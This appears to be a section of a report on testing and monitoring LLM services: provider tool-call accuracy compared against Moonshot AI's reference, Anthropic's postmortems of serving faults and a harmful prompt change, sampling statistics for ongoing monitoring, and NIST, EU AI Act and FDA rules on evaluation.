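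| Provider | Tool calls made | Calls that obeyed the schema | Agreement with Moonshot AI on when to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Agreement is twice the number of requests on which both services called a tool, divided by the total number of calls the two services made. Groq's calls were all valid, but its decisions about whether to call a tool often differed from Moonshot AI's. A buyer who checked only the format would have missed this difference. Together had the reverse problem, with more than a quarter of its calls failing the schema check.

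Moonshot AI set its pass mark in a way worth copying. It ran its own service several times and found agreement between runs averaged 84% and never fell below 82.7%. It then accepted any provider above 80%; a mark of 95% would have failed its own service.

Moonshot AI sells access to the model, so it benefits when competing providers score badly. It also uses its own behaviour as the reference, so a provider that made better decisions about tools would lose points. The schema results don't have this weakness, because whether a call obeys the schema doesn't depend on how Moonshot's own service behaves. All the figures are more than a year old, and they don't carry over from one model to the next. For example, DeepInfra's share of valid calls fell from 100% to 86.9% on Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version.

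Moonshot AI later reported in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had seen. The company now enforces a temperature of 1 in its own service's reasoning mode. Its full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, and includes a mathematics test with very long answers because short tests can miss some faults in the serving software. A team that only buys access doesn't need the full set. It can run its own test items through each provider it is considering, and again whenever it switches.

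### Retesting after release

Systems also change while they are in use. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's servers in August and early September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests from 5 August and 16% at its peak on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company spread traffic. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in a compiler, could exclude the most likely token from consideration, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

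Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users reported. The company gives several reasons, including that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and that the evaluations weren't sensitive enough. Averaging alone would make such a fault hard to see. If an affected request were 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average success rate would drop by 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were affected, and by 3.2 points at the peak. A user whose requests went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some customers got far worse results than the average suggests, while a tester on an unaffected server might have seen no decline. Anthropic has since begun running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

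A prompt change can do similar damage. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and two models scored 3% lower on one of them. It withdrew the instruction four days after release. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to this prompt, removes lines one at a time to see what each does, and releases risky changes gradually.

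The effect can be much larger in small models. When Commey appended a set of generic rules to the prompt for Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of passes on a test of answering questions from documents fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Stricter output instructions had improved the same model's data extraction. A team that changes a prompt to fix one task should therefore rerun the tests for all the other tasks.

Format is the easiest of the three measures to watch after release, because software can check every live response without an answer key. With 10,000 calls a day and an invalid rate of 0.5%, about 50 responses a day would be invalid, give or take about 7, so a jump to 80 would be noticeable the same day.

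Measuring correctness requires a fixed set of items with known answers. Suppose a team runs 200 such items daily on a model that varies from run to run as much as GPT-4.1 did on the LeetCode problems. The daily score would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a 3-point drop could be due to chance. The weekly average would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the same drop would be clear. Running each item three times on some of those days would also show changes in pass^3.

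Some faults appear only in situations that tests never create. Another error in Claude Code made the model lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It got through code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use, and the company took more than a week to find it. Monitoring therefore still needs to include user complaints, sorted by date and compared with a log of recent changes.

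### Official requirements

As of December 2026, official documents give teams little help with choosing the numbers. NIST published AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations, as a draft in January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. Researchers at Princeton University say the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. A second NIST draft, from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

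The European Union goes further, though its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Article 15 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their life, but sets no figures. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

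Teams could agree on the pass marks for the next model update before they see its results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that contain AI, allows a similar approach. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer agrees with the FDA in advance which changes it may make to a device and what performance the changed device must reach. A change within the plan then needs no new application, provided the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final but nonbinding. Its broader guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, was published as a nonbinding draft.
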